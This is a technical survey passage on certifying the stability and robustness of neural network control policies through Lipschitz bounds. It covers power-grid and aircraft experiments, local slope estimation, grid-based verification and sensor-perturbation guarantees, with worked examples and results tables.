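For the aircraft, the objective to be minimised is 1,000 times the squared size of the state plus the squared size of the action, so it mainly rewards a quick return to formation. The results show that a policy can improve on a nominal controller while its slopes stay limited. They are weaker evidence that the policies are good in absolute terms, because the nominal controllers were designed mainly for stability, and Jin and Lavaei don't report how well a linear controller optimised for the same objective performs.

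On the power grid, the unregulated policy at first performed slightly better than the regulated one. After about iteration 500 its performance began to fall, and it eventually lost all its earlier gains and started to destabilise the grid. Its Lipschitz constant kept growing during training. The regulated policies also improved substantially on their starting point, and their performance didn't collapse.

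Jin and Lavaei attribute the decline to noisy gradient estimates and high sensitivity to the step size, and they blame the growing Lipschitz constant for the damage to the grid. The experiment supports limiting the slopes during long training runs, but it doesn't show that the limit must be the certified one, since a looser limit or a smaller step size might also have prevented the collapse.

### Later tests on the same grid

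Jin and Lavaei published a journal version of the work in 2020. Later studies used the New England grid again but with different controllers and proofs, so they test the general approach but don't replicate the certified limits.

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, study controllers that adjust the power from solar panels, batteries and other equipment connected to the grid through electronic inverters. Each controller reads only the frequency at its own bus and draws power out of the grid when the frequency is too high. The paper proves that the grid is stable if every controller's response increases with frequency, however steep it is, so the sign of the slope is enough. The proof uses an energy-like function of the angles and frequencies. An increasing response can only remove energy, for the same reason that u = −kx is safe for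 every positive k on the plant dx/dt = −x + u.

The training method also enforces the sign of each controller's slope. Each controller is a network of ReLU neurons that switch on one after another as the frequency moves away from its nominal value. The slope after each switch is a sum of weights, and the method parametrises the weights so that this sum can't be negative. The response therefore increases at every frequency, including those that never occur in training.

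To test whether the constraint was necessary, Cui and colleagues also trained networks without it. The training loss converged, but the resulting controllers caused large oscillations on the simulated grid. Each training run covered only two seconds of grid behaviour. The training loss gave no warning of the oscillations, unlike in Jin and Lavaei's experiment, where performance fell before the collapse.

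The proof by Cui and colleagues guarantees convergence from a somewhat smaller region than they claim, which is every state in which the angles of connected buses differ by less than 90 degrees. The energy falls while the angles stay in that range, but a large enough initial difference in frequency can push them out of it. The proof therefore covers only the states in that range whose starting energy is too low for the angles to leave it.

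*Leveraging Predictions in Power System Frequency Control* (2023) later tests increasing networks on a grid with 50 generators and 145 buses, five times as many generators as in the New England system. *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (2026) also uses increasing networks, with 20 hidden neurons, but trains them on the 39-bus grid for the slower task of bringing the frequency back to its nominal value at low generation cost.

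*Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (Gu, Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2021) is a direct successor to the 2018 experiment, but its stability proof uses the network's weights instead of limits on the policy's slopes. The policy receives measurements of the ten generators' angles but not their frequencies. It is a recurrent network, whose memory lets it use past angles to make up for the missing frequencies. After every learning step, a semidefinite program moves the weights to nearby values for which it can prove stability. On the grid, the proof guarantees that the state shrinks by at least 2% per 0.2-second time step, up to a constant factor.

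In the grid experiment, every plotted trajectory of the certified policy converged, and the policy reached its best reward after a single correction of the weights. Ordinary policy gradient learning ended with a lower reward, and its trajectories diverged for some starting states. This agrees with Jin and Lavaei's finding that unconstrained learning can destabilise the grid. But Gu and colleagues used a linear model of the grid, so their guarantee on this task doesn't account for the sine terms that Jin and Lavaei included.

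### A different aircraft and a much stricter limit

A global limit can also be too tight for a policy to perform well. Takase, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning via Spectral Normalization*, trained policies on a linear model of a research aircraft that NASA built as a 5.5% scale version of a twin-engine airliner. The model has a gain of 30.8, so the small-gain test requires the policy's Lipschitz constant to be below about 0.032. They met this limit by holding the spectral norm of each of the network's three weight matrices at 0.31, which gives a product of 0.030. The policy was provably stable but performed poorly.

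Takase and colleagues then limited only the two hidden layers, to a norm of 1 each, and let the output layer grow. Its norm reached 24, so the product of the norms was about 740 times the small-gain limit. After training, they used the method of Yin and colleagues to certify stability for starting states in a region around the equilibrium, but not for distant ones. The policy could control the aircraft. It performed almost as well as a policy without limits and had a larger certified region.

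## When one steep region sets the limit everywhere

The certificate Takase and colleagues found for their steeper policy covers only starting states near the equilibrium. Excluding distant states can make a proof much easier, because a global Lipschitz constant is the policy's steepest slope anywhere, even at observations that never occur.

Take the plant dx/dt = −2x + u and a policy with slope −1 for |x| ≤ 1 and slope −10 beyond. The plant has a gain of ½, so the small-gain test requires a Lipschitz constant below 2. The policy fails this test with its global constant of 10 but passes with its local constant of 1 for |x| ≤ 1. A state that starts at 0.5 decays as e^(−3t) and never reaches the steep part, so the slope there has no effect on it.

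In this example the slopes all lie in [−10, 0], and their signs would also prove stability from every starting point. But suppose the slope beyond |x| = 1 is +10. For x above 1 the loop is then dx/dt = 8x − 11, and a state that starts at 1.5 grows without limit, so no proof of global stability is possible. The policy is still safe for small x, but only a local analysis can show that.

### Proving that the state stays inside

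The two policies are identical for |x| ≤ 1, so they have the same local Lipschitz constant there, even though one loop always settles and the other can diverge. The local constant is therefore useful only with a proof that the state stays in the region where the bound holds. Control engineers call a region invariant if every trajectory that starts in it remains in it.

For |x| ≤ 1, the local bound gives |u| ≤ |x|, and therefore

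d(x²)/dt = −4x² + 2xu ≤ −2x².

The state can leave the region only by crossing |x| = 1 outwards, which is impossible because x² falls at a rate of at least 2 there. The region is therefore invariant, so the inequality holds at all times and the state converges to zero.

A disturbance can break this argument. If a constant disturbance of 4 adds to the action, the loop inside the region becomes dx/dt = −3x + 4, which carries the state past 1. The slope of +10 there then makes the state diverge. The local bound can guarantee that the state stays inside the region only if the disturbance is always smaller than 1.

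With several states, the shape of the region matters as well. Suppose that the closed loop follows

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂
dx₂/dt = −x₂

as long as both states lie between −1 and 1. A trajectory that starts at (0.5, 0.5) leaves this square within 0.2 seconds, because x₂ pushes x₁ up faster than x₁ decays. The quantity x₁² + 25x₂² changes at the rate −2(x₁ − 5x₂)², so it never rises. The ellipse x₁² + 25x₂² ≤ 1 is therefore invariant, and it fits inside the square, but it covers only 16% of the square's area. An engineer who knows the slopes throughout the square can use them, with this ellipse, only for starting states in that 16%.

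The local Lipschitz constant can also make the region smaller than necessary. In the two-slope example, it jumps from 1 to 10 as soon as the region includes points beyond 1. But the proof only involves comparing the state with the equilibrium, so |u| < 2|x| is enough. With a slope of −10 beyond 1, the action has size 10|x| − 9 there, and the condition holds for |x| < 1.125.

### Estimating slopes within a region

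The usual way to bound a network's slopes in a region is bound propagation. It calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that can reach each neuron. A ReLU neuron's slope is uncertain only when its range includes zero.

The two-slope policy, with −10 beyond |x| = 1, can be written as a linear term and two ReLU neurons:

u = −x − 9ReLU(x − 1) + 9ReLU(−x − 1).

For |x| ≤ 0.8, the inputs of both neurons stay between −1.8 and −0.2, so both are off and the slope is exactly −1. For |x| ≤ 1.2, both input ranges include zero. Treating the neurons as independent allows slopes from −19 to −1, because each neuron contributes −9 when it is on. This gives a bound of 19, but the true local constant is 10 because x can't be above 1 and below −1 at the same time. Splitting the region at −1 and 1 and bounding each piece separately would give the true value. The exact algorithm LipBaB uses this kind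 of splitting.

ECLipsE-Gen-Local combines ranges with the layer-by-layer semidefinite programs of ECLipsE. The region is a ball with centre c and radius r. At each layer, the algorithm of Xu and Sivaranjani does the following:

1. It uses the matrix M from the earlier layers to bound how fast each neuron's input can change with the network's input. For neuron l, this bound Lₗ is the square root of the l-th diagonal entry of WM⁻¹Wᵀ.
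2. It runs the network on the centre c to get the neuron's input vₗ there. Within the ball, the neuron's input then stays between vₗ − rLₗ and vₗ + rLₗ.
3. It finds the smallest and largest slope of the activation function on that range.
4. It chooses the multipliers with these narrower slope limits and computes the matrix M for the next layer.

If every neuron in a layer has a fixed slope, the layer is linear within the ball, so the algorithm merges it with the next one. For a ReLU network and a small enough ball, this can happen in every layer, and the bound then equals the norm of the Jacobian.

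Xu and Sivaranjani's explicit formula for tanh neurons is wrong when zero lies inside the input range. It uses the slope at whichever end of the range is nearer to zero, so for the range from −1 to 1 it gives 0.42, although tanh has a slope of 1 at zero. A program that used this formula could return a number below the true Lipschitz constant. Their general definition, which takes the largest slope over the whole range, is correct.

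As the ball grows, the bound rises for two reasons. First, the policy may actually be steeper farther from the centre. For a single tanh neuron whose input is 2 at the centre, the slope there is 0.07, but the largest slope is 0.18 if the input can move by 0.5 and 0.42 if it can move by 1. Second, the estimate becomes less accurate because wider ranges leave the slopes of more neurons uncertain. That raises the bounds Lₗ in the next layer and widens the ranges there. Once every range includes all the slopes the activation function can have, the local calculation has no advantage over the global one.

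Xu and Sivaranjani report local bounds that are significantly tighter than those of global methods and that approach the norm of the Jacobian at the centre of the input ball as the ball shrinks. In their comparison on random networks, they used a competing method's global bound whenever that method couldn't compute a local one. Part of the improvement therefore comes from bounding the network over a smaller set of inputs.

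### Choosing the limit and the region together

A designer who hasn't trained the policy yet can choose the slope limit and the region at the same time. Talukder and Kumar, who add a network to a linear controller, set this up as an optimisation problem. The computer looks for the linear gain K, the network's Lipschitz limit L and a set S of starting states. Every network within the limit that outputs zero at the equilibrium must keep all trajectories from S in a given safe domain and bring them to the equilibrium. Among the solutions, the computer looks for the largest value of

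volume of S + w·L,

where the engineer chooses the weight w. A large S lets the machine start from more states, and a large L gives the training algorithm more policies to choose from.

These two aims conflict. Consider the plant dx/dt = −2x + x³ + u with |u| ≤ L|x|. Its own restoring force weakens as |x| grows, because

d(x²)/dt ≤ 2x²(x² − 2 + L).

The state therefore converges from every starting point with |x| < √(2 − L). This region extends to |x| = 1.41 for L = 0, to 1 for L = 1, and to 0.5 for L = 1.75. Its volume is its length, 2√(2 − L), so the best limit is L = 1 if w = 1 and L = 1.75 if w = 2. The method of Talukder and Kumar describes the plant's nonlinear part by limits on its slope, here 3x², so it would certify a smaller region than this direct calculation.

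The guarantee also covers plants with uncertain parameters, which may vary over time within known bounds, provided that the equilibrium doesn't move. For example, it can cover a pendulum of unknown mass, because upright is an equilibrium for any mass, but not a pendulum in a constant wind of unknown strength, because the wind moves the equilibrium.

The optimisation problem isn't convex, so the algorithm finds only a local optimum. Reinforcement learning then searches for the best-performing network within the limit. It doesn't have to solve a semidefinite program at each learning step, because the certificate already covers every network it may choose. However, the region must be safe for the worst of those networks, even if the one that learning selects would be safe from many more states.

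### Checking a grid of states

A local method can divide a region into small cells, test one state in each, and use a Lipschitz bound only for the untested states, rather than describe the policy across the whole region by one number.

Suppose a proof requires some function h, such as the amount by which a Lyapunov function falls in one step, to be positive at every state. If h equals m at a tested state and has Lipschitz bound K, it is at least m − K·d at distance d from that state, so one test covers every state closer than m/K. The grid spacing can therefore be proportional to m/K, which makes the number of cells proportional to (K/m)ⁿ in n dimensions. If K/m is 100, this is about 10,000 cells in two dimensions and 100 million in four. Halving K reduces the number by a factor of 4 in two dimensions and 16 in four.

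In a small-gain test, a loose bound can make the proof fail. Here, more computation can make up for a loose bound as long as the margin m is positive everywhere, but the amount needed grows so quickly with the state dimension that this is practical only for systems with a few state variables.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, apply such a grid to plants with random noise. They want to prove that the system reaches a target set without first entering an unsafe set, with a probability of at least ρ. Their certificate is a second neural network V, which must satisfy three conditions:

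- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state.
- Until the system reaches the target, V falls on average at every step wherever it is below 1/(1 − ρ).

Because V is never negative and falls on average, the probability that it rises from 1 to 1/(1 − ρ) is at most 1 − ρ. For ρ = 0.99, V must rise a hundredfold before the system reaches an unsafe state, and it does so in at most 1% of runs.

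The policy affects the grid through the third condition. If two states lie a distance τ apart, the policy's actions differ by at most L_π·τ. The plant therefore receives inputs that differ by at most (1 + L_π)τ in total, and the certificate's values at the next step differ by at most Kτ, where

K = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1)

and L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, plant and policy. The condition must hold at each tested state with Kτ to spare.

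This formula uses one constant, L_f, for the plant's sensitivity to both states and actions. Badings and colleagues use separate constants and replace L_f(L_π + 1) with L_x + L_u·L_π. In one of their tasks, which involves obstacle avoidance, L_x = 3 and L_u = 0.2, so for a policy with a Lipschitz constant of 10, the bound falls from 33 to 5. On a two-dimensional grid, this reduces the number of points by a factor of more than 40. A steep policy takes a lot of computation to verify only if its actions strongly affect the next state.

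### Cheaper bounds and uneven grids

The computer has to recompute K every time the networks change, so the Lipschitz estimates must be fast. Badings and colleagues measure distances by the sum of absolute entries and weight each neuron by how strongly it affects the output. Their example is the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 2ReLU(−x₁ + x₂).

The matrix norm here is the largest column sum of absolute entries. It is 5 for the first layer and 2 for the output layer, so the plain product is 10. But the output layer multiplies the first neuron by only 1. Counting that neuron at half weight reduces the first layer's norm to ½·4 + 1 = 3, and the product to 6.

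Writing ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2 tightens the bound further. The x/2 term is linear, so for that term we can multiply the two weight matrices before taking the norm. Their product is the row (2, 1), whose norm is 2, so the bound becomes ½(2 + 6) = 4. This is the true Lipschitz constant, because the slope with respect to x₁ is 4 when only the first neuron is on.

Badings and colleagues compared their estimates with LipBaB's on networks trained for a linear plant with ρ = 0.99. Their method took 0.2 milliseconds per network after an initial compilation. LipBaB ran until it found the exact constant or reached a ten-minute limit.

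| Network | Weighted norms | LipBaB's final bound | Time until LipBaB was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, 2 hidden layers | 2.40 | 1.84 | 47 s |
| Policy, 3 hidden layers | 2.82 | 2.08 | 153 s |
| Certificate, 2 hidden layers | 131.9 | 92.1 | 4 s |
| Certificate, 3 hidden layers | 225.9 | 225.0 | over 566 s |

LipBaB computed the exact constants for the networks with two hidden layers, which shows that the fast bounds for those networks are 30% to 43% too high. Since K depends on the product of the policy's bound and the certificate's bound, the errors compound. But a method that takes minutes would be hard to use in a loop that repeatedly changes both networks.

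All these constants are global, but the cell size varies across the state space. The verifier starts with a coarse grid and splits only the cells where the test fails. If the certificate violates a condition at the tested state, a finer grid can't help, so the verifier returns that state to the training algorithm as a counterexample. Otherwise, it chooses the new cell size based on how far the test was from passing.

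In a two-state task with ρ = 0.9, a grid with varying cell sizes needed about 150 million cells, while a uniform grid with the smallest cell size would have needed 27 billion. In a three-state task with the same ρ, the numbers were 140 million and 13 trillion. In a uniform grid, a few places with a small margin set the spacing everywhere, just as a steep region sets the global Lipschitz constant.

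At ρ = 0.95, the method still succeeded within an hour in only two of five runs on the two-state task, which had unsafe areas between the start and the target. Badings and colleagues tested no system with more than three states. Their training algorithm also adjusts the policy when it finds counterexamples, so the verified policy may differ from the initial one.

*Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) propagates slope intervals through the policy and bounds the slopes separately in each piece of the region, so a steep piece doesn't raise the bound in the others.

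### Certificates for very high probabilities

When ρ is close to 1, the certificate itself must be steep. With ρ = 0.9999, it must rise from at most 1 at the starting states to at least 10,000 at the unsafe states. In the linear task of Badings and colleagues, the two sets of states are only 1.15 apart in the norm they use. Any valid certificate for that task therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 8,700, however accurately it is estimated.

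Badings and colleagues solve this by training a network V for the logarithm of the certificate, which only has to rise from 0 to 9.2. This lowers the smallest possible Lipschitz constant from 8,700 to 8. The condition on the average must still hold for the original certificate, so the verifier checks that the average of exp(V) falls.

The logarithm helps because an exponential is steep only where its value is large. A global constant for exp(V) applies the steepness near the unsafe states to every cell. On the logarithmic scale, the correction is a percentage of the local value. Suppose ρ = 0.9999, the logarithmic certificate has K = 20 and the cells have size 0.001. Where the certificate's logarithm is 5, its value is about 148. The global correction subtracts 200 from this, which leaves a negative bound that the average cannot satisfy, because exp(V) is always positive. The logarithmic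 correction subtracts only 2%, or about 3. For the global constant to give an equally small correction, the cells would have to be 67 times smaller in each direction, which means about 4,500 times as many cells in two dimensions.

With the logarithmic certificates, Badings and colleagues verified policies for probabilities up to 99.9999%. The same idea helps where an ordinary certificate has low values. If the network's last activation is Softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, its slope at an output value of V is 1 − e^(−V). When V is 0.1, the slope is less than 0.1, so the verifier can use a correction about ten times smaller.

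### A cost function that flattens near the target

*ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* replaces a global constant with a bound that varies continuously with the state. With this bound, the guaranteed distance from the target shrinks from order √δ to order δ, where δ is the network's largest error in imitating the re-planning controller.

Let v(x) be the cost of the best plan from state x. With the exact controller, v falls at every step by at least c‖x‖² for some constant c. The network's error moves the next state by at most bδ, where b measures how strongly actions affect the plant. If v has the global Lipschitz constant L, this error can raise the cost by Lbδ. The guaranteed decrease outweighs that only while

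c‖x‖² > Lbδ,

so the guarantee stops at a distance proportional to √δ.

But v is nearly flat around the target, where it reaches its minimum of zero. For the simple cost v = x², moving from x to x + s changes the cost by 2xs + s², which is small when both x and s are small. The actual cost is a sum of squares of planned states and actions. Each of these is zero if the system starts at the target, and each changes at a limited rate with the starting state. It follows that, for some constant c₀,

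|v(x) − v(y)| ≤ c₀ · max(‖x‖, ‖y‖) · ‖x − y‖.

Near the target, the error now raises the cost by about c₀‖x‖bδ, plus a term of order δ². Balancing this against c‖x‖² gives a distance proportional to δ. This makes sense for a linear plant because, away from the constraints, dividing all states, actions and errors by ten leaves the equations unchanged, so the final distance should also shrink tenfold.

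The constants determine whether the new bound is better in a particular case. In the paper's example, an object moves along a line and the action sets its acceleration. For trajectories that start with v below 185.9, putting the paper's constants into both formulas gives the following guaranteed final values of v.

| Action error δ | With the global constant | With the state-dependent bound |
|---|---|---|
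| 0.0078 | 37.7 | 46.5 |
| 0.0009 | 4.37 | 0.63 |
| 0.00009 | 0.44 | 0.006 |

The global constant gives a better guarantee than the state-dependent bound at an error of 0.0078, the largest the paper's theorem allows. The two guarantees are equal at an error of about 0.0063, and below that the state-dependent one is better by a growing margin. Both are valid, so an engineer can use whichever bound is smaller.

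The middle row is for a real network with three hidden layers of eight neurons. An exact optimisation method verified its error over the whole starting region. The region with v ≤ 0.63 covers 1% of the starting region's area. All 60 simulated trajectories entered it within nine steps and then continued to the target, so the state-dependent guarantee is still conservative. This is because it allows for the largest error at every state.

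The paper also derives a network size that is always sufficient for the required accuracy. This size depends on the ratio of the predictive controller's global Lipschitz constant to δ, raised to the power of the number of states, much like the number of cells in a grid. For this two-state example, the formula led to a network with about 10¹⁵ parameters, while the network that passed the check had 177.

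Errors do less harm far from the target, so a network can also be less accurate there. If the error is at most a small enough multiple of ‖x‖, the state converges all the way to the target. The paper approximates this bound by scaling the network's inputs and outputs so that the permitted error shrinks near the target, down to a small minimum.

The test used a chain of six masses with 12 state variables and two networks of 77,187 parameters each. With a target region of radius 0.001, the ordinary network met its required accuracy at only 0.02% of the test states, while the scaled network met its looser requirement at 99.4%. Because the scaled network missed its requirement at the other 0.6%, the theorem doesn't strictly cover it either. In simulation, the ordinary network brought the masses to rest about 0.0009 from the target, and the scaled network about 0.0000004 from it. Far from the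 target, the scaled network was less accurate, with errors of up to 0.18 compared with 0.008 for the ordinary network. For trajectories that started there, this raised the total cost by only about 0.05% over that of the exact controller.

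## What the bound guarantees when observations are perturbed

Most of the certificates so far assume that the policy reads the plant's state correctly. Real sensors are noisy or biased, and an attacker may tamper with their readings. For a single reading, a Lipschitz bound gives an immediate guarantee. If the observation is off by v, and v is no larger than e, then

‖π(x + v) − π(x)‖ ≤ L‖v‖ ≤ Le.

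The bound holds at every observation and requires no model of the plant. But it limits only how much the perturbation can change the action at that moment, and later states depend on how the plant responds to the changed action.

### How errors add up

A wrong action moves the plant to a slightly wrong state, where the next reading may be wrong again. Compare a run with sensor errors to a run without them, and let d be the distance between their states. Suppose that one step of the plant multiplies a difference in state by at most a and a difference in action by at most b. Then

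next d ≤ a·d + bL(d + e).

If a + bL is below 1, two runs that start from the same state stay within bLe/(1 − a − bL) of each other. For the plant 0.5x + u with L = 0.3, this bound is 1.5e. If a + bL is 1 or more, the inequality gives no bound that holds for all time, even if the loop is stable.

This estimate ignores the sign of the response, as the small-gain test does. A better estimate puts the limit at bLe/(1 − c), where c is the factor by which the closed loop shrinks differences in state. For u = −0.3x on the same plant, c is 0.2 and the limit falls to 0.375e. Finding c requires analysing the plant and the policy together.

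A bound on the reward also requires knowing how the reward changes with the state. A drift of 10 centimetres may not affect a car's reward on a wide road, but at the edge of a cliff it may send the car over.

### An unstable plant needs a minimum slope

Consider the plant x_next = 1.2x + u, which drifts away from zero by 20% per step if left alone. The policy is u = −k(x + v), where the sensor error v lies between −e and e. Together they give

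x_next = (1.2 − k)x − kv.

The loop is stable for k between 0.2 and 2.2. Each sensor error shifts the next state by kv, and every later step multiplies that shift by 1.2 − k. In the worst case all the shifts add up, and the long-run error is

ke · (1 + |1.2 − k| + |1.2 − k|² + …) = ke/(1 − |1.2 − k|).

This equals ke/(k − 0.2) for k up to 1.2 and ke/(2.2 − k) above that. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the state if the errors are instead random and independent, with standard deviation s.

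| k | Factor 1.2 − k | Worst long-run error | With random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 3e | 0.69s |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.67e | 0.70s |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.2e | 1.2s |
| 2 | −0.8 | 10e | 3.33s |

With k = 0.3, a wrong reading changes the action by a quarter as much as with k = 1.2, but the worst state error is 2.5 times as large. A smaller Lipschitz constant can therefore make the closed loop more sensitive to reading errors. The most damaging reading error for k = 0.3 is a constant bias, because the loop removes only 10% of the resulting state error per step and the effects accumulate. For k = 2, it is one that changes sign at every step. Random errors rarely follow either pattern for long, so k = 0.3 would perform better than k = 1.2 in a test with random noise.

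On this plant, no policy that outputs zero when the reading is zero can guarantee a bound on the state below 1.2e. An adversary can make the reading zero whenever the state is between −e and e. The policy then outputs zero and the state grows, so a state at e moves to 1.2e.

Such a policy also can't stabilise the plant if its Lipschitz constant is below 0.2. Its action is never larger than L|x|, so

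|x_next| ≥ 1.2|x| − L|x| = (1.2 − L)|x|.

When L is below 0.2, the factor 1.2 − L is above 1, so every trajectory that doesn't start at zero grows without limit, whatever the shape of the policy. With L = 0.1, the state at least doubles every eight steps. The pendulum of Yin and colleagues also requires a minimum L, set by gravity. A training method that keeps lowering L to improve robustness will eventually produce a policy that can't stabilize either system.

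### Keeping the state within a range

The L2 gain is an awkward measure for sensor errors that never stop, because their total energy has no limit. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, instead limit the size of the error at each step and look for a range that the loop never leaves. Their certificate for a stable linear plant has two main conditions:

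- As long as every reading stays within some limit ȳ, every action stays within some limit ū.
- As long as the actions stay within ū and the errors within their own limit, the plant keeps every reading within ȳ.

If both conditions hold and the plant starts at rest, no signal can be the first to leave its range, so all of them stay inside forever. Software that verifies neural networks checks the first condition. The second follows from summing the absolute values of the plant's response to a single pulse. A third condition of the same kind covers errors in the plant model.

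The state can stay bounded even if the policy has no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose a policy for the plant 0.5x + u outputs −0.1 for positive readings and 0.1 for negative ones. It jumps at zero, so no finite L exists. But its action never exceeds 0.1 in magnitude, and a pulse of that size produces states of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, which add up to 0.2. The state therefore stays within 0.2 however wrong the readings are. Even with a perfect sensor, though, it doesn't settle and ends up alternating between about 0.067 and −0.067. The certificate proves that the state stays bounded, which is weaker than stability. Wang, Weng and Daniel argue that the difference matters little when persistent errors would keep the state moving anyway.

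If the plant is unstable, the method splits the policy into a linear part that stabilises the plant and a remainder, then applies the two conditions to the remainder. The linear part can be the Jacobian at the equilibrium or the average of linear upper and lower bounds on the network. For the policy −k(x + v) above, the remainder is zero and the method returns exactly the worst-case errors in the table.

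Wang, Weng and Daniel tested the method on a cart that balances a pole, using a three-layer ReLU network with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. They first had to change the usual reward because many policies with perfect training scores became unstable in longer simulations. The sensor error affected only the measured pole angle. Their baseline was the small-gain test for peak sizes, with a Lipschitz constant for the relevant range.

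The baseline could certify sensor errors of at most 0.014 degrees, however far the pole was allowed to lean. With a permitted lean of 0.7 degrees, the new method certified errors 5.3 times as large, about 0.074 degrees. The comparison favours the baseline, because its Lipschitz constant was estimated by sampling and may be too low. Wang, Weng and Daniel attribute the whole gap to the tighter description of the network, but part of it may arise because their method also tracks each signal separately, while the baseline uses one norm for all of them. They prove that their conditions hold whenever the baseline's do, so the new method always certifies errors at least as large as the baseline does.

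One attack sets the sign of the sensor error at each step to push the pole as far as possible at a chosen later time. With errors of up to 0.07 degrees, it moved the pole by 0.44 degrees, while a million steps of random errors of the same size never moved it by more than 0.073 degrees. The attack excites the loop's resonance, which random errors seldom do. For errors below the baseline's limit of 0.014 degrees, the attack reached the certified range, so the certificate is tight there. For larger errors, the attack fell short of the certified range.

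The method also certified a version of the policy whose output was rounded to discrete levels. Another test used a plant model estimated from simulated 30-step episodes with random actions. After 100 episodes, the certified errors were close to those for the true linearised model. The limits on the model error came from resampling the data, so they hold only with high probability.

### Policies that copy an expert

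A policy learned from demonstrations copies the expert imperfectly and relies on imperfect sensors. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti, 2021) trains a policy with Lipschitz constant at most L on the actions of an expert that minimises an unknown cost. If the copy differs from the expert by at most ε throughout a ball of radius r, and the sensor error is at most e, then the copy's action on the sensor reading differs from the expert's action at the true state by at most Le + ε.

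The rest of the guarantee comes from the expert's own closed loop, which converges exponentially under their assumptions on the plant and the cost. If it shrinks differences by a factor c per step, and b again measures how strongly actions affect the plant, the copy's trajectory stays within

b(Le + ε)/(1 − c)

of the expert's. Al Makdah and colleagues also prove that the state stays in the ball if Le + ε is small enough.

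For the plant 1.2x + u, suppose the expert is u = −0.5x and the ball is |x| ≤ 1. The expert's loop multiplies differences between states by 0.7 at each step, and with this exact rate the condition for staying in the ball is Le + ε ≤ 0.3. A copy with L below 0.5 must differ from the expert by at least 0.5 − L somewhere in the ball, and ε must be at least that large. At L = 0.2 this minimum is already 0.3, so the condition allows sensor errors only for L above 0.2, the minimum found earlier. At L = 0.3 it allows sensor errors up to e = ⅓. The worst long-run error, 3e, then just reaches the edge of the ball, so the condition is exact in this case.

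The Lipschitz limit L also affects how well the copy generalises. At a distance δ from the nearest demonstration, the expert's action changes by at most L*δ, where L* is the expert's Lipschitz constant, and the copy's changes by at most Lδ. The copy's error there is at most its training error at that demonstration plus (L + L*)δ. Lowering L shrinks the second term but can raise the training error, because the copy may no longer fit the expert.

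In the first experiment, a simulated vehicle followed a path, and the expert had a Lipschitz constant of 0.51. A copy whose Lipschitz constant was limited to 1 reproduced the expert exactly. A copy limited to 0.1 followed the path less well, but sensor errors of up to 0.5 hardly changed its performance, whereas the expert and the exact copy got worse. A wheeled robot whose expert had a constant of 16.65 showed the same pattern with limits of 50 and 0.5.

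Al Makdah and colleagues conclude that improving performance with perfect sensors may be possible only by reducing robustness. The plant 1.2x + u is a counterexample if one measures performance by the state alone. Raising k from 0.3 to 1.2 makes the state converge faster and also reduces the worst error from 3e to 1.2e. Their vehicle doesn't drift away exponentially when left alone, so it can tolerate weak control. They also discounted costs by a factor of 0.82 per step, so a cost 20 steps later counted for only 2%, and errors that build up slowly had little effect.

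### From actions to reward

Reinforcement learning usually measures a policy by its discounted return, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, prove that sensor errors of at most e at every step lower the expected return by at most αLe. For a policy without randomness,

α = (1/(1 − γ)) · (L_r + γ·R_max·L_P/(1 − γ)),

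where R_max is the largest reward per step, L_r the Lipschitz constant of the reward and L_P that of the plant. The plant's constant measures how quickly the probabilities of the next state change with the current state and action.

This definition of L_P rules out deterministic plants. If the current state and action fully determine the next state, two slightly different actions can lead to two different states, each with probability 1. The next-state distribution then changes completely, however small the difference in action, so L_P is infinite. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to deterministic policies on the plant 1.2x + u or in ordinary deterministic simulators.

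Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to that plant makes L_P about 4.8. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than the maximum return of 100. For sensor errors of 0.01, the theorem guarantees a smaller loss only if L is below about 0.21. The policy needs a slope of more than 0.2 to stabilise the plant, so the theorem gives a meaningful guarantee for hardly any useful policy.

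For policies that choose actions at random, the plant's constant isn't needed. A small sensor error only slightly changes the probability of each action, and if the policy takes the same action anyway, the future is unaffected. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, bound the loss for such policies by

2 · (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · R_max · c·L·e,

where c depends on how random the policy is. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of c·L·e is about 19,800 times R_max. Rewards between −R_max and R_max can change the return by at most 200 times R_max, so the bound is informative only if c·L·e is below about 1%. The reason is that the proof lets every changed action cost all future reward, and a 1% chance per step adds up over the roughly 100 steps that matter at this discount. For Gaussian actions with a standard deviation of 1 and sensor errors of 0.1, L would have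 to be below 0.25.

Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that their bound on L, a product of matrix norms, can be loose, but they use it to argue for pruning, which means setting some of a network's weights to zero. Pruning never raises this bound, but it can raise the true Lipschitz constant. For example, the network 3ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x) has a slope of at most 1. Deleting the second output weight lowers the bound from 5.1 to 4.2 but raises the true constant from 1 to 3. The title of their paper is therefore correct about the certificate but not about the policy.

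In experiments, Lipschitz limits helped much more than these bounds can prove. Wu and colleagues trained networks to copy expert policies in four simulated tasks, with and without a limit, and tested them under random errors and two kinds of learned attack. These are the average rewards without errors and under the most damaging of the three perturbations.

| Task | Limit | No errors: without / with limit | Worst tested errors: without / with limit |
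|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50 | 3,340 / 3,330 | 889 / 1,094 |
| Walker2D | 30 | 4,378 / 4,370 | 1,394 / 2,268 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,399 / 5,313 | 2,348 / 3,548 |
| CartPole | 10 | 483 / 473 | 186 / 207 |

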